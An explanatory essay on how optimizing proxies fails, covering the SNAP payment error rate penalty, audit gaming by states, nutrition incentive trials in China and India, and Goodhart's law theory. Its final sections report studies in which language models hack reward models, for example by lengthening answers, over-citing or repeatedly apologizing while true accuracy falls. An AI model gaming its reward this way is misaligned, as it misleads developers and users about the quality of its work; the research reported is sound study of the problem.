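Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of pay, *w*, for a worker with one measured task and one unmeasured task:

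*w* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and *σ*² is the variance of the random error in the measurement.

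With *B*₁, *B*₂, *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ all equal to 1, the best rate *w* is 1 if the tasks don't compete and the measurement is exact, so the worker should receive the full value of what she adds. If the tasks compete, with *C*₁₂ at 0.5, *w* falls to 0.5. If the measurement is also noisy, with *rσ*² at 1, *w* falls to about 0.29. If *C*₁₂ is still 0.5 but the unmeasured task is worth more than twice as much as the measured one, *w* is negative, and an employer who can't charge workers for good results should pay a flat salary. If the tasks help each other, *C*₁₂ is negative, and paying for the measured task improves the other one too.

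### The payment error rate in American food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives poor American households money for groceries each month. The federal government pays for the benefits, but the states decide who qualifies and for how much. A law passed in July 2025 will make most states pay part of the benefits from October 2027, and the size of a state's share will depend on its *payment error rate*.

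Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, sets out the formula:

*R* = Σ *f*(*Bᵢ*) / Σ *Bᵢ*

*Bᵢ* is the benefit the state pays to household *i*, and *f*(*Bᵢ*) is the amount counted as an error. For an eligible household, this is the difference between the benefit paid and the correct one, in either direction, but differences of $58 a month or less count as zero. For an ineligible household, it is the whole benefit. Auditors work out the correct amounts for a random sample of recipients. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reports a national error rate of 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025, mostly from overpayments.

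Changing the tolerance alone can change the rate a lot. According to USDA records, the tolerance was $5 until 1999 and $37 in 2020. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2025) reports that raising it from $25 to $50 in 2009 lowered the measured rate by an estimated 15 percent, although states had not become any more careful.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
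| 6% to under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state's share will normally depend on its rate three years earlier. For the first year, states can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates.

The case for the penalty is that states have been spending federal money rather than their own. AEI's *SNAP’s New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt, But Necessary Tool* (2026), from a conservative think tank, points out that the error rate averaged 6.6 percent from 2017 to 2019 and has risen sharply since. The tolerance for small errors has become more generous over that time, so it does not explain the rise. Errors also hurt families, who may receive too little or have to pay back money they have already spent.

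### Which households raise the rate

The formula does not count families that the state wrongly refuses. Suppose a state pays $100 million in benefits, of which $10 million is in error. Its error rate is 10 percent, so it owes 15 percent of the cost, or $15 million. Some eligible households are hard to verify, perhaps because the parents' earnings vary or the children move between relatives. These households receive $5 million of the benefits, including $1 million in errors. If the state drops them all, it has $9 million of errors in $95 million of benefits, a rate of about 9.5 percent, and owes only 10 percent of the cost, or $9.5 million.

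The state has saved $5.5 million by cutting off families who were entitled to help. Only $0.5 million of this comes from running a smaller programme, and the other $5 million comes from moving into a band where the state pays less. If the formula counted the refused benefits as errors, the error rate would have risen to at least 14 percent.

Corinth shows that the formula also rewards some enrolment. Adding a household lowers the state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below that rate. The dropped households had an error share of 20 percent, compared with the state's 10. But a parent with no income and complete paperwork may qualify for a large benefit with almost no risk of error, so a state that wants a lower rate has good reason to find her. If the state in the example had instead enrolled such households, adding $6 million in benefits and no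 errors, its rate would have been 10/106, or about 9.4 percent.

This is a fair correction to the common claim that the penalty simply rewards refusal. But after enrolling the extra households, the state owes $10.6 million, which is $1.1 million more than if it had dropped the others. It also needs staff to find and interview the extra households, and the same law cuts the federal share of administrative costs from 50 to 25 percent. The formula also doesn't help the hard-to-verify children, who are still a risk to the state however poor they are.

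Underpaying a family raises the rate more than overpaying it by the same amount, because an underpayment also shrinks the total in the denominator. In a large state with rate *R* and total benefits *B*, underpaying one household by *d* dollars raises the rate by about *d*(1 + *R*)/*B*, provided *d* is above the tolerance. Overpaying it by *D* dollars raises the rate by about *D*(1 − *R*)/*B*. The two are equal when

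*D* = *d*(1 + *R*)/(1 − *R*)

When a state's error rate is 10 percent, underpaying a household by $100 raises the rate as much as overpaying it by $122. An overpayment of up to $58 lowers the rate, because it adds to the benefits but not to the counted errors. If a state with average benefits of $300 and average errors of $30 overpaid every household by $58, and its counted errors stayed the same, its rate would fall from 10 to 8.4 percent. Deliberately paying the wrong amount is illegal, but a state could still lean towards generosity in doubtful cases.

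Corinth suggests dividing by the benefits that households should have received, which would remove both effects and make the rate a more accurate measure of waste. The change is less clearly an improvement for children, because a family that gets $100 too little is worse off than one that gets $100 too much, and the current formula happens to reflect this.

### Better states that owe more

A late addition to the law delays payments for the states with the highest error rates. The delay is one year for a state with a rate of at least 13.33 percent in 2025, and lasts until fiscal 2030 for a state with a rate that high in 2026. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) report in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* that New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 percent in a year, the largest fall of any state, and may now owe roughly $100 million. Delaware, whose rate rose to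 16 percent, owes nothing in the first year.

Georgia could owe money if its rate improves but not by enough. The rate was 15.21 percent in 2025. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that the state will owe about $500 million in fiscal 2029 if its 2026 rate falls just below 13.33 percent, but nothing that year if the rate is 14 percent. Corinth concludes that states in this position may find it safest to make no effort to improve until the exception ends.

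The two middle bands, for the 5 and 10 percent shares, are also narrow compared with the measurement error. Each is only 2 percentage points wide. In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) report an average standard error of about 1.1 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval more than 4 points wide. In 2023, federal reviewers checked only 155 cases in Delaware and 428 in Wisconsin, the smallest and largest numbers for any state. Illinois had a measured rate of 9.91 percent that year. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that if this were its true rate, a new sample would have had a 51 percent chance of giving it the 10 percent share and a 46 percent chance of the 15 percent share.

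The same noise weakens the incentive in the worked example. With a standard error of 1.1 points and no exception for high rates, a state whose true rate is 10 percent would owe about $12.3 million on average. Dropping the hard-to-verify families would lower that to about $10.6 million, so the expected saving is under $2 million instead of $5.5 million. But noise also creates an incentive for states that would have none if the measurement were exact, because a state with a true rate of 9 percent can no longer be sure which band its measured rate will fall in.

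Bauer and Schanzenbach go further and call a state's share largely random. That seems too strong, since in Corinth's figures the states' 2024 rates explain 76 percent of the variation in their 2025 rates. Some states are more accurate than others, but chance often decides which of two neighbouring bands a state falls into. The older federal penalties, which still exist, handle this better because they apply only if the lower end of a state's confidence interval is above 105 percent of the national rate for two years in a row.

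### A separate measure for wrongful denials

The federal government checks refusals using the case and procedural error rate. Reviewers look for mistakes in a sample of cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits. The national rate rose from 23 percent in 2016 to 44.5 percent in 2023, according to USDA.

FRAC (2026) gives an error rate of 43.81 percent for 2024. The sample contains only cases that ended in refusal, so it leaves out all the eligible families whom states accepted. The rate also counts procedural faults, late decisions and badly written notices. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that an unclear letter makes a case an error even if the state was right to refuse. FRAC is therefore wrong to interpret a rate above 50 percent as meaning that a state wrongly turned away more than half of its eligible applicants and participants.

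The figure is too low in other ways. FRAC points out that if a mother can't get through on the phone for her interview, the state records the denial as correct because she didn't complete it. The rate therefore doesn't show how many eligible children the states turn away. A programme could find out by counting wrong decisions separately from bad letters, and by calling a sample of the people who missed their interviews.

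A high rate of wrongful denials doesn't raise the share of benefits a state has to pay. Until 2018, the government paid bonuses for good performance on several measures, including wrongful denials. Congress then ended the bonuses, and the new law tied billions of dollars to payment errors alone. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, except that the government does measure the second task, avoiding wrongful denials, but measures it badly and doesn't base any payment on it.

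### When the auditors wanted a low rate

State employees carry out the first round of audits, so a state can also lower its error rate by finding fewer of its own mistakes. From 2010, Virginia's social services department employed Julie Osnes Consulting to help reduce its error rate. In a later settlement, reported by the Department of Justice, Virginia's department admitted that the firm had trained the state's reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct.

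Wisconsin used the same firm and received bonuses for 2009, 2010 and 2011 that it was not entitled to, according to the Department of Justice. Texas, Alaska, Louisiana and the consultant also settled, and the government had recovered over $36 million by the time of the Louisiana settlement. Anchorage Daily News (2017) found an archived page where the firm advertised that its 11 client states had won 96 percent of the $30 million bonus pool for 2013. Alaska, one of those states, received $482,032, part of it for having the lowest payment error rate. In 2025 Alaska's rate was 23.15 percent, the highest in the country.

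USDA suspended its annual error rates after finding problems in 2014 and later changed how it runs the reviews. Federal staff now recheck about a third of the cases in each state's sample. But the incentive to cheat is now much greater. The bonus pool was $30 million a year. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that states will owe about $9 billion, 300 times as much, in the first year of cost sharing.

### Why fewer families receive food assistance

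Corinth reports that the number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, while unemployment rose from 4.1 to 4.3 percent. The fall has continued. *SNAP tracker map shows states where most people lost food assistance* (Blake, 2026) gives the latest figures from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research institute. By August 2026, 5.7 million fewer people were receiving benefits than in July 2025, a drop of nearly 14 percent. In the 29 states with data by age, the number of children receiving benefits had fallen by 1.6 million.

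The penalty is only one possible cause. The same law extended work requirements to adults up to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14, and ended eligibility for some refugees and asylum seekers. Enrolment was already falling slowly before the law passed.

In *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (an October 2026 post), the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calls the penalty the most likely reason participation is falling more than expected. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had predicted 2.8 million fewer recipients in an average month of fiscal 2026, but the actual drop was heading for about 4.5 million. CBO had assumed the penalty would have no effect before 2028. The argument is plausible but indirect, because CBO may have underestimated the effect of the work requirements.

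The Center estimates that about 2 million of the 5.5 million people who had left by July were children. That is about 36 percent, close to the roughly 40 percent of recipients who are normally children. If work requirements for adults explained most of the fall, children should be a much smaller share of those who left, unless many parents who lost their own benefits also stopped claiming for their children. Paperwork that removes whole households fits the figures better. The estimate of 2 million is uncertain because the Center had to extrapolate from the states that publish ages.

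Corinth compared states to test whether the penalty was driving the fall in households. States with error rates between 6 and 13.33 percent have the most to gain from lowering them in 2026, because that year's rate can reduce their bills for both 2028 and 2029. States below 6 percent already owe nothing for 2028, and those above 13.33 percent may do better by staying there. If the penalty were the cause, the middle group should have lost the most households.

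| Payment error rate in 2024 | States, including the District of Columbia | Average change in households, June 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 8 | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | 33 | −10.3% |
| Above 13.33% | 10 | −7.2% |

The middle group lost the most, but without Arizona its average was −9.0 percent. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and they disappeared when Corinth gave larger states more weight. Grouping the states by their 2025 rates led to the same conclusion.

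This is useful evidence that states didn't respond in proportion to the money at stake, but it can't show that the penalty had no effect. The method compares each group with the others month by month, so it would miss an effect common to all states, as Corinth acknowledges. For example, the law could have frightened every state into asking for more documents. States may also have reacted without calculating what they stood to lose. Georgia's error rate is so high that it had no financial reason to cut errors in 2026, yet Bergh and Rosenbaum report that it now makes most households renew their eligibility twice as often. Even states below 6 percent have reason to worry, since Nebraska would pass that threshold if its rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point.

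Arizona shows most clearly how a state's response can affect children. Shortly after laying off hundreds of eligibility workers, the state set a goal of an error rate below 6 percent and began to demand more documents. Some applicants said they had to get a signed statement that nobody else lived in their home. Others could not get through on the phone for the required interview. By April, the state had half as many households on SNAP as in June 2025. It then stopped requiring proof of who lived in the home unless there was a reason for doubt, and enrolment recovered a little. In October, enrolment was still 43 percent lower than in July 2025, a drop that included about 161,000 children.

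Need can't have halved in ten months, so many of these families were probably still eligible. But staff shortages, work requirements and the penalty all affected Arizona at once, and no study has separated their effects. The penalty very likely contributed to the fall there, but nobody yet knows how much of the national fall it explains.

States are also still changing their rules. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* counts roughly 100 bills in 35 states in 2026, including several that make citizens prove their citizenship. Congress may postpone the payments until fiscal 2030 under a farm bill that leaders of both parties on the agriculture committees presented on 6 December 2026 (Higham, 2026, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*). If the bill passes, states will have more time to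 hire and train staff, which reduces errors more slowly than asking for another document but does less harm to eligible families.

### Paying school principals to reduce anaemia

A programme can also pay for a change in the child's body, which is closer to the child's wellbeing than payment accuracy is. Miller, Luo and colleagues tested this in a trial in 72 primary schools in north-west China (*Effectiveness of provider incentives for anaemia reduction in rural China*, 2012). The children were mostly 9 to 11 years old, and many had too little haemoglobin, the iron-rich protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

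The researchers left 27 schools alone. They gave principals at 15 schools information about anaemia, and principals at another 15 the same information and a subsidy. Principals at the last 15 received the information, the subsidy and a payment that depended on how far anaemia fell among their pupils. These principals could choose how to reduce anaemia, for example by buying vitamins, changing the school lunch or persuading parents to serve more meat.

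| Group | Rise in haemoglobin compared with untreated schools (grams per litre) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.5 | −1.1 to 4.1 |
| Information and subsidy | 0.8 | −1.8 to 3.3 |
| Information, subsidy and performance pay | 2.4 | 0 to 4.9 |

In the schools with performance pay, the rise corresponded to a fall of about a quarter in the share of children with anaemia. That is a worthwhile gain, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to show how much of it came from the payment and how much from the information.

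The effect of the anaemia payment was 8.6 grams per litre larger in schools whose principals already received rewards for good academic results. Under the multitask model, it would have been smaller if the two goals had competed for the principal's time. The goals probably supported each other, since children with anaemia tire easily and find it harder to concentrate. However, the researchers had not assigned the academic rewards at random, so those principals may have differed in other ways.

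A later Chinese trial, *Can Bureaucrats Really Be Paid Like CEOs?* (Luo, Miller and colleagues, 2020), varied the size of both the incentive and an unrestricted grant to the school. Incentives reduced anaemia only when they were large. Larger grants also reduced it, but cost more for the same result. Adding a large incentive to a large grant reduced anaemia no further. A government that already funds its schools properly may therefore gain little from performance pay.

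### Paying Indian childcare workers by weight

India's *anganwadi* workers hand out food, weigh children, advise mothers and run a preschool. Singh and Masters (2017), in *Impact of caregiver incentives on child health*, studied 160 of their centres, which served more than 4,000 children. They randomly assigned workers either to a fixed bonus or to payments that depended on the children's nutritional status, and followed a comparison group on ordinary salaries. Mothers in all three groups received information about nutrition.

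Over three months, performance pay reduced the share of underweight children by about 5 percentage points. Workers put in more effort and talked more with mothers, who then gave their children more calories at home, so the children probably really were eating better. The study also reports that they grew about a centimetre more than they otherwise would have, which is surprisingly large for children who normally grow six or seven centimetres a year.

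The fixed bonus cost less but had smaller and less certain effects. Performance pay had the clearest advantage among children near the thresholds for malnutrition, which suggests that workers concentrated on the children most likely to change category. A ministry with a stunting target might do the same. Paying workers for each child's weight gain, and paying more for the thinnest children, would reduce this problem.

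The gains in weight continued when the researchers renewed the incentives. After the payments stopped, the children in the different groups grew at similar rates again, so a government that wants the extra improvement to continue would probably have to keep paying for it.

*Performance bonuses in the public sector* (2020) compared two ways of dividing a prize in a trial with 85 workers and about 2,000 children in Chandigarh. Some workers competed for a single prize, and others shared the money in proportion to the gains their children made. After three months, the share of underweight children was 4.3 percentage points lower with the shared prize, and three months after that it was 5.9 points lower. The difference came mainly from the weaker workers, who had little hope of winning a single prize but could still earn something from a shared one.

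This evidence doesn't show that paying for improvements in children's weight would be safe on a national scale. The trials were short, and the workers knew that researchers were watching. Anyone running a permanent scheme would have to check whether the children were learning less, because workers may take time from preschool for meals and visits. They would also have to decide who weighs the children.

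### Weights that workers record themselves

Indian workers normally weigh the children themselves and enter the results in Poshan Tracker, the app that also matches faces. Their figures look much better than those from independent surveys. For the National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, trained teams visited a random sample of homes. The app's figures below are approximate and come from mid-2024.

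| | National survey, 2019–21 | Workers' records, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stunted | 35.5% | about 35% |
| Underweight | 32.1% | about 17% |
| Wasted | 19.3% | about 6% |

Indian children may have become better nourished between the two dates, and the children whom workers measure are not a random sample. But it would be odd for underweight to halve and wasting to fall by two-thirds while stunting stayed the same. Overstated weights would produce this pattern, because stunting depends only on height and age. A real and rapid improvement in weight would also produce it, because children gain weight much faster than height. We can't tell from national totals which explanation is right.

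To tell whether wrong weights come from carelessness, a faulty scale or deliberate changes, someone has to weigh the same children again. Suppose an auditor visits a centre within a few days of the regular weighing and reweighs 20 children. If half of the recorded weights are too high and half too low, the worker is probably careless or has a scale that sticks. If 18 are too high, the scale may read too high, which the auditor can test with a known weight. If the scale is accurate and the errors are mostly among children who would otherwise have counted as underweight, the worker probably adjusted the figures.

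As with the arm tape, workers have reasons to record a weight that is too low or too high. A low weight gets a severely undernourished child a larger ration, while a high one pleases the supervisor. Pay that depends on weight would make high entries more tempting. If a child is 200 grams below the threshold, writing down 300 extra grams would earn the same reward as getting the child past it with weeks of better meals.

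A programme that bases pay on children's weight therefore needs someone whose pay isn't affected to do the weighing, or at least enough unannounced checks to make false entries risky. Auditors need protection from the same pressure to report good results. In the American case, the bonuses went to the states whose reviewers had learned to overlook mistakes.

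## Deciding how hard to optimize the score

An agency can optimize a score harder by tying more money to it, as Congress did with the payment error rate. It can also accept a smaller share of applicants, or use software to search for whatever scores best. Whether optimizing harder helps children depends mainly on why their scores differ from their needs.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four causes of failure, which often occur together. *Regressional* failure comes from ordinary error. A child with a very high score for need usually has a high need and an error that raised the score, so choosing by score also selects for error. For example, the households that look poorest in a survey will include some whose interviewer forgot to record their land.

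*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases no longer holds at extreme values. Faster weight gain usually means a treated child is recovering well, but a child who gains weight extremely fast may be swelling with fluid.

*Causal* failure happens when the agency changes the proxy, expecting that to advance the goal. For example, giving every poor family a refrigerator would improve their poverty scores far more than it would improve their meals.

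*Adversarial* failure requires someone else with different aims, like the Colombian officials who lowered families' scores. Strategic classification deals with this kind.

An agency that only sorts children, without intervening, can run into regressional and extremal failure, but not causal or adversarial failure. These failures also need different remedies. Measuring each child again reduces ordinary error, but it doesn't change the incentives of a mayor who wants votes.

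### Selecting from a noisy score

Suppose score and need both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of *r*. A child whose score is *s* standard deviations above average then has an expected need *rs* standard deviations above average. If a programme takes the highest-scoring share *q* of children, their average score is *φ*(*z*)/*q*, where *z* is the cut-off and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the normal curve there. Their average need is *r* times their average score. The table uses an *r* of 0.5 and gives everything in standard deviations above the average child.

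| Share selected | Average score | Average need | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2.5% | 2.34 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

With this kind of error, the average need of those selected keeps rising as the programme becomes more selective. But the gap between their scores and their actual need also widens, so a funder who assumes the two are equal will be more disappointed by a very selective programme than by a lenient one.

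A programme with 200 places can select the top 2.5 percent of children instead of the top 20 percent by registering 8,000 children instead of 1,000. The children it helps will have two-thirds more need on average, which may well justify the cost of registration. A ministry could reach the same average by keeping 1,000 children on the register and cutting the places to 25, but 175 children would lose their help.

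*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI, calls regressional failure the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In this example, the correction halves every score, which corrects the funder's expectations but doesn't change how the children rank.

The children's order can change if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose that need has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the error has a variance of 3 for a single score and 1 for an average of three. By Bayes' rule, a child's expected need is a quarter of a single score or half of an average of three. A child with a single score of 3 has an expected need of 0.75, while a child with an average score of 2 has an expected need of 1 and should come first.

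Suppose a ministry tests 100 equally accurate poverty formulas, and each test has an independent random error of 1 percentage point. The formula that scores best will appear, on average, about 2.5 points more accurate than it is. The ministry can detect this error by testing that formula again on new data.

### Why the largest errors matter most

The result above depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution. Suppose one child in five is in need, and each child's score is an error plus 1 if the child is in need or 0 if not. To reach a cut-off of 5, a child in need requires an error of at least 4, and any other child requires an error of at least 5. The share of children reaching the cut-off who are in need therefore depends on how much rarer the larger errors are.

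The table shows the share of selected children who are in need, for four invented kinds of error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential errors have a mean of 1. Under the power law, the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, for *x* of at least 1. In the last column, the children who are not in need have power-law errors, and the children in need have normal errors with the same average.

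| Cut-off | Normal | Exponential | Power law | Power law only for children not in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 67% | 58% |
| 3 | 81% | 40% | 46% | 68% |
| 5 | 97% | 40% | 33% | 16% |
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 26% | 0% |

With normal errors, an error above 5 is about 110 times as rare as one above 4, so a high cut-off keeps out nearly everyone who isn't in need. With exponential errors, each one-point increase makes an error 2.7 times as rare, and raising the cut-off doesn't change the share of the selected group that is in need. With power-law errors, an error above 10 is only 1.4 times as rare as one above 9. As the cut-off rises, almost everyone who passes does so because of a huge error, and the share in need falls back towards the 20 percent that a lottery would find. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves these three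 patterns for goals that vary continuously, as long as the error is independent of the goal.

The last column shows what can happen when the error depends on need. If the families who need help least have the most extreme errors, perhaps because of personal ties to the mayor, tightening the cut-off helps at first, but tightening it further eventually selects almost none of the children it should.

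Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four outcomes:

| Outcome | As the cut-off rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score still tracks the goal among those selected, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The score stops tracking the goal among those selected, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
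| Strong | The average goal falls towards its minimum |

By these definitions, the normal errors above are benign, the exponential and independent power-law errors are weak, and the case in the last column is strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more broadly, for any case where further selection lowers the goal.

The 2025 results rest on the narrow assumptions that the score equals the goal plus an error and that optimizing means raising a cut-off without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two examples. The outcome is benign when the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. It is strong in the second example, where the goal follows an exponential distribution and the cases with the lowest goal tend to have the largest errors. Surprisingly, the goal fell faster in that example when the errors had a thinner tail. A designer therefore needs to know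 which cases have large errors as well as how large the errors get.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb that selecting a share smaller than √(1/*r*² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is 14 percent for a correlation of 0.99 and nearly half for 0.9. For a poverty score with a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives more than 100 percent, which would rule out any selection. But the rule shouldn't stop anyone from using a poverty score, because it comes from an analysis of small errors with heavy tails. With normally distributed errors, each stricter cutoff selects needier children on average, even at a correlation of 0.5.

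A programme can learn something about its own errors by looking at its most extreme scores. Someone reading an arm tape is rarely wrong by more than a few millimetres, but typing mistakes and invented answers can produce errors of any size. In the Pakistani communities where 11.5 percent of children had an implausible WHZ, a programme that took the lowest values from the raw file would probably have selected many mistakes. Extreme scores can also be real. If need has a heavier tail than the error, as it might in a famine that strikes a few villages, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the highest scores are an excellent guide to need.

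### What the objective leaves out

Optimizing a score can harm children through what the score omits, even if it measures everything it covers perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people value several things but the objective counts only some of them. All of these things draw on shared resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases.

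Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, everything the objective omits will be at its minimum. If an omitted good were above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the optimizer could still raise the objective by reducing that good a little and using the freed resources for a good the objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content, but their numbers apply equally well to a childcare centre. Suppose that children's wellbeing is the sum of the meals, hygiene, play and comfort they receive, and that the squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100. The ministry's objective counts only meals and hygiene.

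| | Meals and hygiene, each | Play and comfort, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.0 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Best for the children | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Best for the objective | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the score helps the children at first, because the centre began with too little food and hygiene. Once food and hygiene each pass 5, the children lose more in play and comfort than they gain from any further increase. The score keeps improving even then, so the ministry can't see the turning point in its figures.

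How low the omitted goods can fall matters a great deal. If a rule kept play and comfort at 4 each, pushing the objective to its limit would leave a total of 19.7, still better than the starting point. The second theorem therefore guarantees harm only under two conditions. First, at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any given level, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed, bounded set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. When both conditions hold, optimizing any fixed objective that leaves something out eventually does more harm than good, whatever algorithm is used.

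The payment error rate omits wrongful denials in this way, and the staff time that could prevent them is a shared resource. The theorem does not establish how soon the harm begins, and it assumes that nobody changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if the optimizer leaves the omitted goods untouched, or if people revise the objective often enough and the optimizer changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up.

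### Some pressure can be better than none

In the childcare example, the best result came from pushing an incomplete objective part of the way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove something similar for a much more general optimizer, which chooses its plans to maximize

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the default plans)

The default plans are the best anyone could choose without knowing anything about the particular situation. The optimizer stays very close to them when *λ* is near zero and optimizes only the proxy when *λ* is very large.

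Marklund and colleagues show that a proxy containing very little information about the real goal can still, at some level of *λ*, give better results on average than the default plans, provided that some of those plans are better than others. They also show that an unrestricted and sufficiently capable optimizer will do worse than the default unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the goal. They call these two results together Goldilocks' Law.

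The useful half of the law is a proof that some good combination of proxy and pressure exists. A designer who already has a proxy can't use the proof to find the right level of pressure, or even to be sure that a right level exists for that proxy. The alarming half relies on the strong assumption that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value. They argue that the change makes little difference, but leave a fuller treatment to later work.

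Maier and colleagues argue that strong Goodhart failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimization, because the proxy's error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. That reason is a judgement about the likely errors, and the theorems about tails don't establish it.

### What happened when researchers optimized language models

Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this goes wrong. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices. Then they optimized answers against a small model and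 checked the results with the large one.

In one of their two methods, called best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The large model's score for these answers rose and then fell, following

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from what the model would have written anyway. The peak comes at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than they were at the start. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

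Normal errors that are independent of the goal can't cause such a fall, as the selection table showed. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal failure. For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary answers, and a reward model that learns this will keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra words have stopped helping. Larger reward models held up better. No people judged the answers, so the experiment can't show what happens when people misjudge them.

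In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in behaviour they already know. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking is then optimizing that proxy until the true result is worse than the base policy's. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and in language model training, the correlation held under the base policy and broke down under optimization.

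Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the true result will improve by at least a certain amount if training includes a large enough penalty for moving away from the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty has to be. Their penalty takes into account the situations a system gets into as well as the actions it takes, and it worked better than the usual penalty, which compares only actions, in all four settings they tested. Gao and colleagues had found that the usual penalty did no more than stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on their choice of settings.

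Newer systems show the same divergence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy checklists of criteria for medical answers. Its score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and then declined, while its checklist score kept rising to 72 percent. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent could earn points for searching a lot, citing sources and using the right format. Its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model gave higher scores to answers that contained apologies, and the language model learned to keep apologizing.

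Performance on the real goal doesn't always improve before it declines. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal model on 320 questions before and after training. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes, while its answers grew longer and cited more sources. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of 476. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, in which performance on the goal can also improve steadily, or decline and then recover. The paper adds that a proxy does no harm if it is wrong by the same amount for every answer, because the ranking stays correct.

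An average can also hide the damage. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a robot's overall success rate can rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. Similarly, a feeding programme's recovery rate could improve while more of the children with oedema die.

Developers can slow the decline by retraining the reward model on new human judgements, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one before.

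### How far the comparison holds

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares people who design AI systems with people who write contracts. Both have to turn a goal into something others can carry out, and both lose part of the goal in doing so. A welfare ministry is in the same position when it writes eligibility rules or pays clinics for results. The comparison is weaker when the ministry simply chooses which children to help.

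A welfare office can only choose among children who already exist, while a language model can get a high score by writing an answer that no person would write. The office also searches much less. Taking the top share *q* of a group produces a KL divergence of ln(1/*q*), which is 1.6 for the top 20 percent and 3.7 for the top 2.5 percent. Keeping the best of 60,000 answers produces about 10, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more. They warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, but keeping the best of *n* answers and taking a top share are nearly the same operation.

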